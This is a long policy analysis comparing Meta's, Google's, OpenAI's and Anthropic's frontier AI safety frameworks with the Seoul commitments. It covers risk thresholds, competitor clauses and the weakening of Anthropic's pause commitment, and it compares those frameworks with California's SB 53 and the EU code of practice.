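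Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this text in April 2026. It keeps the method and the three risk levels but changes the responses at the upper two.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Model gives significant help towards a scenario: "Do not release" | Deployment "could substantially contribute" to a scenario: "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical | Model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk: "Stop development" | Continued development could substantially contribute, or deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk: "Develop with Mitigations" |
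| Who decides on release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered |

Meta's 2026 text still contains a halting commitment that covers development and deployment, although it replaces "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations" and deletes the sentence promising to stop. The underlying rule has changed less than the label. Under the 2025 text, Meta would resume development once it had found adequate mitigations. Under the 2026 text, it will continue developing a critical model only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta also concedes that some critical models need security that is incompatible with active development, because too many people would have to handle the model.

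The new triggers are also stricter in that they depend less on what rivals' models can do. On a natural reading, a model can't "uniquely enable" an attack that a rival's model already enables, so the 2025 threshold would have become harder to reach as rivals' models improved. The new wording, "could substantially contribute", mostly avoids this problem. Meta also now judges whether a harm is new by comparing it with a world without general-purpose AI.

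Meta has used this process at least once. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) stated that without mitigations the model might reach the high level for both cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

### The conditions and what became of them

Google and Meta both published frameworks with conditional commitments in the week before the Seoul deadline. Google DeepMind (2025) said in the second version of its framework, dated 4 February 2025, that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In its framework of 3 February, Meta promised to protect the weights of a critical model only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

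OpenAI added a competitor clause two months later. If another developer releases a High or Critical capability system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly announce the change and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Finally, it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

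| Condition | What it could weaken | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025: what other developers adopt | The whole framework | Sentence gone; comparisons with rivals' models now form part of the risk decision |
| Meta, February 2025: commercial practicability | Protection of a critical model's weights | Unchanged |
| OpenAI, April 2025: a rival's unsafe release | Safeguards in the affected area | OpenAI still applied this framework to Astra in September; revision promised |

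Google's April 2026 text no longer makes adoption depend on rivals and keeps only the milder observation that some mitigations work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". But its rules for accepting risk still let Google take rivals into account. When Google decides whether a model's misuse safeguards are good enough, it may consider that similarly capable public models have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. It may also treat its security as adequate because it matches the security of comparable models.

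In practice, this could matter more than the old sentence did. Google would have found it embarrassing to abandon its framework publicly because competitors hadn't written one. Under the new rules, it can accept a higher risk for one model at a time while still following the framework, and it doesn't have to announce that a rival's conduct affected the decision. OpenAI's clause is stricter as written because it sets conditions. However, OpenAI also lists "the baseline risk from other deployments" among the things its Safety Advisory Group considers in every decision about safeguards, without those conditions. The group could therefore give weight to a rival's poor safeguards without invoking the competitor clause.

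Meta's limit concerns cost, so it isn't strictly a competitor clause. Oddly, in both versions it applies to critical-risk models but not to high-risk ones, so the promise of security is weakest for the most dangerous models.

### Does paragraph IV leave room for them?

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, raised this objection on the day of the deadline. Johnston found nothing in the Seoul commitments that lets a company drop its promises because others are doing worse or because keeping them is bad for business. In Johnston's view, a company that says it will secure its models when this is commercially practicable has promised only to do what suits it. Johnston saw some value in companies stating their intentions publicly, but wanted them to label these statements as intentions.

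The objection is right about Google's 2025 sentence, since Google hasn't promised to halt anything if it can choose whether to adopt the framework at all. It goes too far if it treats all of Meta's framework as empty, because "commercially practicable" limits only one kind of mitigation at one risk level, and Meta's promise to stop development didn't depend on it. The limit still conflicts with paragraph IV. If theft of a critical model could lead to a catastrophe and Meta can't afford the security to prevent it, paragraph IV requires Meta not to develop the model, while Meta's table requires only the security it can afford.

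OpenAI and Google have a better defence. The commitments allow thresholds based on estimated risk, so a company could set its threshold by the risk its model *adds*. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, a second may add little risk. Taking the rival's model into account would then be a way of applying the threshold.

But neither company defines its thresholds this way. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools of 2021. Yet both allow comparison with rivals' current models when they decide how much protection is enough. Suppose a model clearly gives novices more help than the tools of 2021 did, but no more than a rival's model released last month. OpenAI would call it High because of the first comparison and could reduce its safeguards because of the second. Paragraph IV ties the response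 to the threshold, but here the response can change while the threshold stays the same.

The clauses turn an absolute limit into a partly relative one, which is weaker than what the companies signed. But I don't think they remove the halting commitment altogether, because OpenAI's clause requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, and Google must still find the residual risk acceptable.

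### Would one company's restraint achieve anything?

The companies argue that safety measures often work only if everyone adopts them. An attacker turned away by one model can go to another. The careful developer then loses customers, and the attack happens anyway. OpenAI says a rival's release could limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes similar arguments from all three leading developers it studies, including Anthropic, which calls safety "a collective action problem".

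This argument has some merit, particularly when the rival has published its weights. If anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of malware, a filter against that malware on another model prevents less harm than it used to. The argument is weaker for model theft when the rival's equivalent is available only through a monitored service, because a thief would gain a copy that nobody can monitor or switch off. A second model with weak safeguards also gives attackers more options, even if the two are similar, because one may be better at planning an intrusion and the other at writing the code.

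The bigger problem is that if developers may lower their security because a competitor's is weaker, the least careful developer sets the level, and it may never have signed the Seoul commitments or published a framework. For example, suppose three developers have equally capable models and their security would otherwise rate 9, 7 and 3 out of 10. If each may match the others, the first two can both drop to 3. Under a rule like OpenAI's, they could drop to just above 3, or less far if going that low added too much risk.

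The Seoul commitments were an attempt to solve this problem, because companies that make the same promises don't have to be careful alone. Google had reason to worry that others wouldn't follow through, and several didn't. But if every signatory had waited for the rest, there would have been no frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common minimum thresholds, measured in a shared way, which any company could exceed. This remedy fits the companies' argument better than private exceptions do.

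### Why the thresholds sit where they do

All three companies describe a procedure for choosing their thresholds, which matches item 7 if a description is enough. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and its Safety Advisory Group approves the analysis behind each threshold. Meta uses similar criteria and holds workshops with experts.

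They say much less about why a threshold isn't slightly higher or lower. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce, for several months, a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI says rapid acceleration is dangerous because new risks could emerge faster than its oversight can handle them, but it doesn't explain why its oversight could cope with progress at four times the 2024 speed but not at five.

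Meta gives more numbers than the others but explains hardly any of them. It rates a model no higher than moderate for its first two cyber outcomes if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 75% threshold would correspond to about 13% per attempt, which is a reasonably cautious trigger for further tests. Meta's example for biological safeguards is more worrying. On the BioTIER test, it would accept a model that refuses or responds safely to 80% of requests, and to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting past the safeguards. Up to 60% of responses to those attacks could therefore be unsafe. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier models, but it doesn't explain why 40% would be enough for any model.

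*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and finds that their threshold levels also differ. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High threshold and Google's critical level describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI considers what a model can do while Google considers how much harm would follow, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google's. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent at Google, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

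OpenAI would probably give a High rating to a model that finds an unknown flaw in a popular web browser and exploits it without human help, because the model automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Meta would probably also rate it high if an attack using the flaw could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Google's assessment would depend on whether the expected harm reached "severe scale", which it does not quantify. OpenAI does define severe harm, and sets the bar very high, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a rough estimate of $500 billion a year for the cost of all the world's cybercrime, so a model that increased the total by a tenth would add $50 billion, which is still below OpenAI's financial figure.

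The paper proposes to translate such thresholds into a common unit, expected annual harm. For each type of attack:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is this figure with the model minus the figure without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, 1,000 attempts a year at a 2% success rate and $5 million of harm per success come to $100 million without the model. If the model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $225 million, and the model accounts for $125 million of that. The paper then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If access for vetted customers carried a fifth of the risk of a public service, the $125 million would fall to $25 million, while open weights could raise it above $125 million.

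A company that published such a calculation would give a reason for its threshold, and critics could dispute the individual numbers. Those numbers would be uncertain, and the paper describes its own values for cyber risk as illustrative guesses. For automated AI research, it replaces the harm estimate with a test of whether AI progress has clearly broken from its earlier trend, which already fits the wording of all three companies' thresholds. For biology, it concludes that the evidence is too thin to support any defensible number. Companies can hardly be blamed for lacking a derivation that independent researchers couldn't produce either, but they could still state which evidence is missing, why they chose a provisional threshold anyway, and what result would make them change it.

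## Anthropic: how the commitment to pause was revised

Google, OpenAI and Meta kept their commitments to halt but attached conditions to them. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced a general promise to pause with one that applies only in two competitive situations. Anthropic has had the top score in most outside assessments, so its revision is a good test of whether a framework that meets the Seoul commitments continues to meet them.

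### The policy at the deadline

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect in October 2024 and was in force at the Seoul deadline. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) followed in May, and its change log lists no changes to the rules on pausing.

The policy pairs capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every model. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as well as theft by most attackers other than states that target Anthropic specifically. ASL-4 would add protection against theft by states, but Anthropic hadn't yet defined it in detail.

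| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop such weapons | ASL-4 expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals |
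| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |

Anthropic added CBRN-4 and split the AI research threshold in two in March 2025, seven weeks after the deadline.

The AI R&D-5 threshold is unusually precise. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. That figure is the product of 4.2 for more computation, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. A model crosses the threshold if two years of such growth happen in one, or roughly 1,200-fold growth (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. CBRN-3 is much vaguer. Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and kept its list of worrying capabilities confidential. It did set a fixed baseline, measuring a model's help against the online resources of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise when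 rivals release new models.

Anthropic promised to fully retest its models whenever effective computing power had quadrupled or six months of other improvements had built up. If it couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold. It applied this rule in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that its model had crossed the threshold for them.

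If Anthropic couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, the policy set out three responses:

1. Use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers.
2. If those aren't enough, withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one or, for a security failure, delete its weights.
3. Pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security is in place.

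The third response depends only on security, so Anthropic could keep training a model that lacked adequate protection against misuse. But the policy opened with a broader commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Together, these passages match paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments.

A footnote qualified them by saying that if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the first version of the policy had reserved this exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic therefore widened the exception about five months after signing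 the Seoul commitments, which include a commitment to halt that has no exception for competitors.

The accountability provisions were stronger. A Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and release decisions, handled reports of non-compliance, and decided jointly with the chief executive whether a model had crossed a threshold. Before a release, the two had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic. Outside experts advised on the tests, and about once a year a third party would review whether Anthropic had followed the main procedures.

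### What triggers a pause now

Anthropic has changed its wording on pausing several times. The current text is version 3.4, which METR's *Published company policies* listed as the latest in November 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the earliest wording.

| Version | Wording | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | Scaling outstrips Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures |
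| 2.2, May 2025 | "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs this standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and either leads the field or has rivals that are all safe |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, plus "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | The addition covers all other cases but obliges Anthropic to do nothing |

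Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced the two situations in which Anthropic must delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

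The new policy differs from the old one if, for example, Anthropic has a model that dramatically speeds up AI research and the company can't protect the weights from state-backed thieves.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All that are close can contain the risk | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
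| One is about to cross the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No required delay |
| Too little to tell | Pause | No required delay |

The last row matters most because Anthropic expects that it often won't have the information to know which situation it is in. The old policy required Anthropic to pause unless it could point to a careless rival, while the new one requires a pause only if Anthropic can establish that no such rival exists.

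"Highly capable" is also a narrow category. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to accelerate it further. Anthropic compares this pace with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. If the baseline were ninefold growth a year, doubling the pace would mean about 81-fold growth a year.

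In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI tools are only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. This fits the threshold's purpose of detecting runaway acceleration. But no other threshold can trigger a required delay, so whenever Anthropic narrows this definition, it also narrows its commitment to halt.

Anthropic removed much of what it had promised on biological weapons. Suppose a model can do the work of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new pathogen. Under version 2.2, it would probably have reached CBRN-4 and needed ASL-4 safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share its findings with policymakers. Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the whole industry but doesn't promise it. It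 doesn't have to delay, whatever its rivals do, unless the model also crosses the AI research threshold. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't maintain the protections it still promises unconditionally.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Version 3.4 of its policy doesn't appear to have required this. One of the two situations in which the policy requires a delay depends on clear evidence that no rival is close, which Anthropic could hardly have had because OpenAI had already released Astra. The other depends on strong evidence about the safety of every close rival. The policy does leave Anthropic free to pause voluntarily, as it clarified in April.

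### What Anthropic added

In return for the weaker commitment, Anthropic promised to tell the public more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after mitigation and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, the report must also describe how Anthropic compares with competitors and what it has done to warn the public. If that comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

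Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It reported meeting two of them within six weeks by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can check goals like these more easily than the old ASL-4 standard, which had no detailed definition, but launching a security project doesn't show that a model is secure.

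Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the decision.

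| Items | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: risk assessment and test results | Matching | Matching for models in use; little on testing during training |
| 3: thresholds | Matching | Present: show where the industry needs strong safeguards, not what Anthropic would refuse to accept |
| 4: monitoring | Matching: retesting schedule and an early checkpoint | Present: reports discuss whether models have crossed a threshold |
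| 5: outside input on thresholds | Present: experts advised on which capabilities to cover | Absent: outsiders comment on reports instead |
| 6: international agreements | Covers chemical and biological weapons but cites no treaty | Same |
| 7: how it chose the thresholds | Matching | Present: explains later revisions |
| 8: examples | Matching | Matching |
| 9: thresholds it is possible to assess | Matching in part: clearest for AI research | Matching in part: clearest for AI research |
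| 10: mitigations | Matching | Matching for current safeguards; mostly goals for later ones |
| 11: process at a threshold | Matching | Present: reports and approvals, with few required safeguards |
| 12: halting | Matching, apart from the competitor clause | Present: one threshold, two situations |
| 13: checks on mitigations | Matching: yearly re-approval | Matching: every report discusses their effectiveness |
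| 14: internal governance | Matching | Matching |
| 15: public transparency | Matching | Matching, in more detail |
| 16: role of outsiders | Matching | Matching in part: nothing on who reviews the policy itself |

The losses are concentrated in paragraphs II and IV, and the gains in paragraph VII.

### The reasons and the critics

On the day of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that three problems had combined. First, its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial hadn't shown that it was high. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the later safeguards. Anthropic rejected defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, which would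 have been worse because it would have hidden the change.

Anthropic quotes a RAND report to support its argument about impossibility, but the quotation doesn't show that the minimum security standard, ASL-4, was impossible to meet. The report calls RAND's security level 5 "currently not possible", while Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 standard with level 4. The quotation is still relevant because Anthropic had said it might need more than ASL-4 for the highest AI research threshold.

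Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes the better argument for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing in a personal capacity. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have security that could withstand state attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. He thinks a pause would have handed the lead to less careful developers and made Anthropic look alarmist, because the evidence of danger would still have been ambiguous.

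Karnofsky also describes enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, since the opposite finding could have been extremely damaging to the company. This is a serious problem, because a threshold doesn't protect anyone if companies won't admit that their models have crossed it. But the pressure is as much an argument against companies judging their own models as against pausing. A company could keep its commitment to pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

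In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so. But he concedes that people easily got the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

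Williams and Freund viewed the revision negatively at first, then more positively. They worry that releasing a model in breach of a pause commitment would have caused an outcry, whereas admitting to high risk in a Risk Report won't, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitment without the new reports. Still, they prefer an honest revision to either pausing and falling behind or keeping the commitment and invoking the footnote. They argue that invoking the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its models added. The same temptation exists under version 3.4, where a small added risk can help justify going ahead, although the board and the Trust must now agree.

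Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4. Version 3.0, released two weeks later, removed that threshold. Despite the timing, Anthropic wasn't escaping an imminent pause, because crossing the threshold would have required a written safety case and ASL-3 security. It already had the security, and it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, which covered some of the same ground as a safety case.

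### Does a published reason release a company from paragraph IV?

The preamble requires companies to publish reasons for their changes. Anthropic has done this better than Naver or xAI, with a long explanation, a change log and marked-up comparisons of most versions. However, Williams and Freund found no explanation of why the policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's separate legal compliance document does cover them.

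Anthropic gave little publicity to its reason for an earlier change. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic may have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4. Anthropic had in fact dropped its commitment to have the tests for each safety level defined by the time it developed models at the level below. It cited unnecessary complexity in the change log, but didn't mention the change in the summary on its updates page. This disclosure probably satisfies the preamble, though barely.

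Version 3.4 fails the separate test in paragraph IV. Anthropic now has a procedure for going ahead with a model whose risk it can't bring below the threshold, if it explains its decision and the right people approve. Paragraph II allows thresholds based on the risk a model adds, but Anthropic sets no limit on added risk either.

The broad reading of the preamble permits the revision because Anthropic published its reasons. Anthropic also made the change before it had to decide whether to pause for any model, which is more honourable than rewriting a rule just before a launch.

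This reading leaves paragraph IV with almost no force when a company most needs to obey it. A developer with a dangerous model could publish a revised policy and its reasons, then release the model later that day. Anthropic's own rules have moved slightly in this direction. Version 2.2 required it to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.4 allows it to publish them on the same day. In a statement quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), the British government announced that the companies had "committed" to halt in the most extreme circumstances, and it didn't present the promise as revisable in this way.

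The preamble allows changes because the science is evolving. Of Anthropic's three reasons, only the ambiguity of its tests is scientific, and it doesn't support dropping the pause. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would already assume that a model had crossed the threshold if the tests were ambiguous. Competition and politics made that approach too burdensome, and both were foreseeable when Anthropic signed. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, and doesn't believe that any frontier company will pause for long because of such a policy.

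A revision can therefore satisfy the preamble and still remove what paragraph IV requires, because the duty to explain a change is separate from the duty to keep a promise. Anthropic's framework no longer contains the full commitment to halt. Through its conduct, the company would breach that commitment only if it went ahead with a model whose risk it couldn't bring below a threshold. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with high-risk systems.

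Anthropic hasn't said whether it still considers itself bound by paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. In version 2.2 of its policy, it wrote that the policy "helps satisfy" the commitments, but that sentence is missing from version 3.4. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the commitments beside the revised policy on its transparency page. If paragraph IV still binds it, Anthropic has committed to less in its policy than it pledged. If the revision amended the pledge, Anthropic should say so on its transparency page.

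## California and EU rules compared with the Seoul elements

A company can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time, as Anthropic did. But the law now also requires some signatories to write documents much like those they promised at Seoul. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the European Commission could begin enforcing the EU's rules in August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

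*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it. This makes the developer's own promises legally binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's AI Act is also binding, but a voluntary code sets out how to comply with it. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to adopt a framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, a company that declines to sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The guide describes New York's law as similar to California's, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious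 incident, rather than California's usual 15 days.

| Items | SB 53 (the RAISE Act is similar, with more detail) | EU code | Compared with Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: risk assessment and test results | Describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and risks from internal use | Light tests throughout a model's life; full assessment at least before release | EU stricter; California looser on training |
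| 3, 9: thresholds that it is possible to assess | Describe its approach to defining and assessing them | Measurable risk tiers, at least one not yet reached | EU stricter; California looser |
| 4: monitoring | No specific requirement | Explain when it will test; forecast when a model will pass the next tier | EU stricter; California looser |
| 5: outside input on thresholds | No specific requirement | Describe any outside influence on decisions to proceed | Both looser |
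| 6: international agreements | Describe its use of national and international standards | Not among the listed contents | Both looser |
| 7: how it chose the thresholds | Justify material changes to the framework | Justify the tiers | EU stricter; California looser |
| 8: examples of intolerable situations | No specific requirement | Develop risk scenarios, not necessarily in the framework | Both looser |
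| 10: mitigations | Describe its approach, including security for unreleased weights | Outline the safeguards for each tier | EU stricter; California similar |
| 11: process at a threshold | Describe how it reviews safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Add safeguards, reassess, decide whether to proceed | EU similar; California looser |
| 12: halting | No requirement | Proceed or not according to whether the risk is acceptable | EU close; California looser |
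| 13: checks on mitigations | Describe its review of whether they are adequate | Assess their effectiveness continuously | EU stricter; California similar |
| 14: internal governance | Describe practices that ensure implementation | Describe who is responsible for each process | Similar |
| 15: public transparency | Publish the framework and summaries of risk assessments | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | California stricter; EU looser for the public |
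| 16: role of outsiders | Describe how third parties assess risks and mitigations | Outside evaluators for most new frontier models | Both stricter on testing models |

### Describing a threshold or setting one

SB 53 is weakest on thresholds. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models that could cause a catastrophe. This implies that the developer has thresholds, so a framework like Cohere's, which has none, would be hard to defend. But the law doesn't require the thresholds to be precise. A company could name "significant help" with a biological weapon as its threshold, describe the experts it consults, and probably comply. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

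SB 53 is more precise about the harm a framework must address. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An attack that killed 200 people would qualify, but it would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

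California's SB 53 also avoids a problem with Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds, which become harder to reach as rivals release better open models. Under SB 53, a developer can disregard the risk from information that the public can already get elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model, such as a rival's chatbot.

The EU code requires much more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must define measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance and compare each model's risk with them. The provider chooses how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify the choice. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, and explain its assumptions. This forecast would give a regulator time to question the planned safeguards before the company needed them, but few of the voluntary frameworks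 contain anything like it.

Setting the tiers beforehand does less than CSET argues to stop a provider from adjusting its tolerance for risk just before a release. A provider must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but the code's measure on updates sets no such interval for later changes. The provider must record how and why it changed the text and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. A company that raised a tier on Monday and released a model on Wednesday might therefore not have to notify the AI Office until the following Monday.

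### Do the rules require a halt?

SB 53 contains no equivalent of paragraph IV. A large developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but the law doesn't specify when the developer must decide against doing so. Since the RAISE Act is so similar, it probably doesn't either.

California's law can still make a halting commitment enforceable if a company chooses to include one in its framework. If Microsoft includes its promise to pause development and deployment in the framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking that promise is a violation. The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework rules out releasing any model that answers more than 5% of dangerous questions would break the law by releasing one that answers 6%, but it could hardly violate a promise to "consider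 all relevant factors."

The EU code comes much closer. In Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies agree to decide "whether or not to proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. CSET reads this as allowing release only when every systemic risk is acceptable. If a risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

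This is a halting commitment for release, and arguably for development too. It is broader than paragraph IV because it also covers "use", and a company could stop developing a dangerous model but still run it internally. However, the code requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market and in certain later situations. During training, the company may rely on lighter tests unless these lead it to look more closely. A dangerous model that the company never intends to release could therefore go without a full decision on whether its risks are acceptable. As under the Seoul commitments, the company makes that decision itself, but under the code a regulator can challenge it.

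### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Anthropic says it sets out tiers for evaluating capabilities and explains how the company approaches mitigations, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

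The Responsible Scaling Policy remains Anthropic's voluntary policy, and Anthropic expects it to sometimes go beyond the law or differ from it. The Seoul pledge is also voluntary, so the scaling policy is the more natural document to compare with it. But the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which the scaling policy no longer covers. It is fairer to assess the two together, since the Seoul text doesn't forbid a company from splitting its framework across documents.

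Reading them together improves Anthropic's coverage of severe risks (items 3 and 8) but doesn't restore its general commitment to halt. Anthropic's account of the compliance framework mentions no such commitment, and California doesn't require one.

The division also affects which promises the state can enforce. Suppose Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor was close, but skipped the delay that its scaling policy requires. The California Attorney General could seek a penalty if the compliance framework contained the same promise. If only the scaling policy contained it, the state would probably have to show that Anthropic had made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a promise that Anthropic made sincerely and later broke might not count as a violation.

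Anthropic may have separated the documents so that its voluntary policy could be more ambitious than a legal text. The separation also lets it drop the more ambitious promises without changing its legally binding framework. In the December announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon their transparency practices "quietly". This is accurate, since a developer may make a material change to its legal framework but must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

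### Signatories outside the rules

Both regimes replace the vague Seoul definition of frontier AI with a threshold for training computation. California's is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its duty to publish a framework applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations and sets no minimum revenue. A company can no longer avoid these duties just by saying that its models aren't at the frontier.

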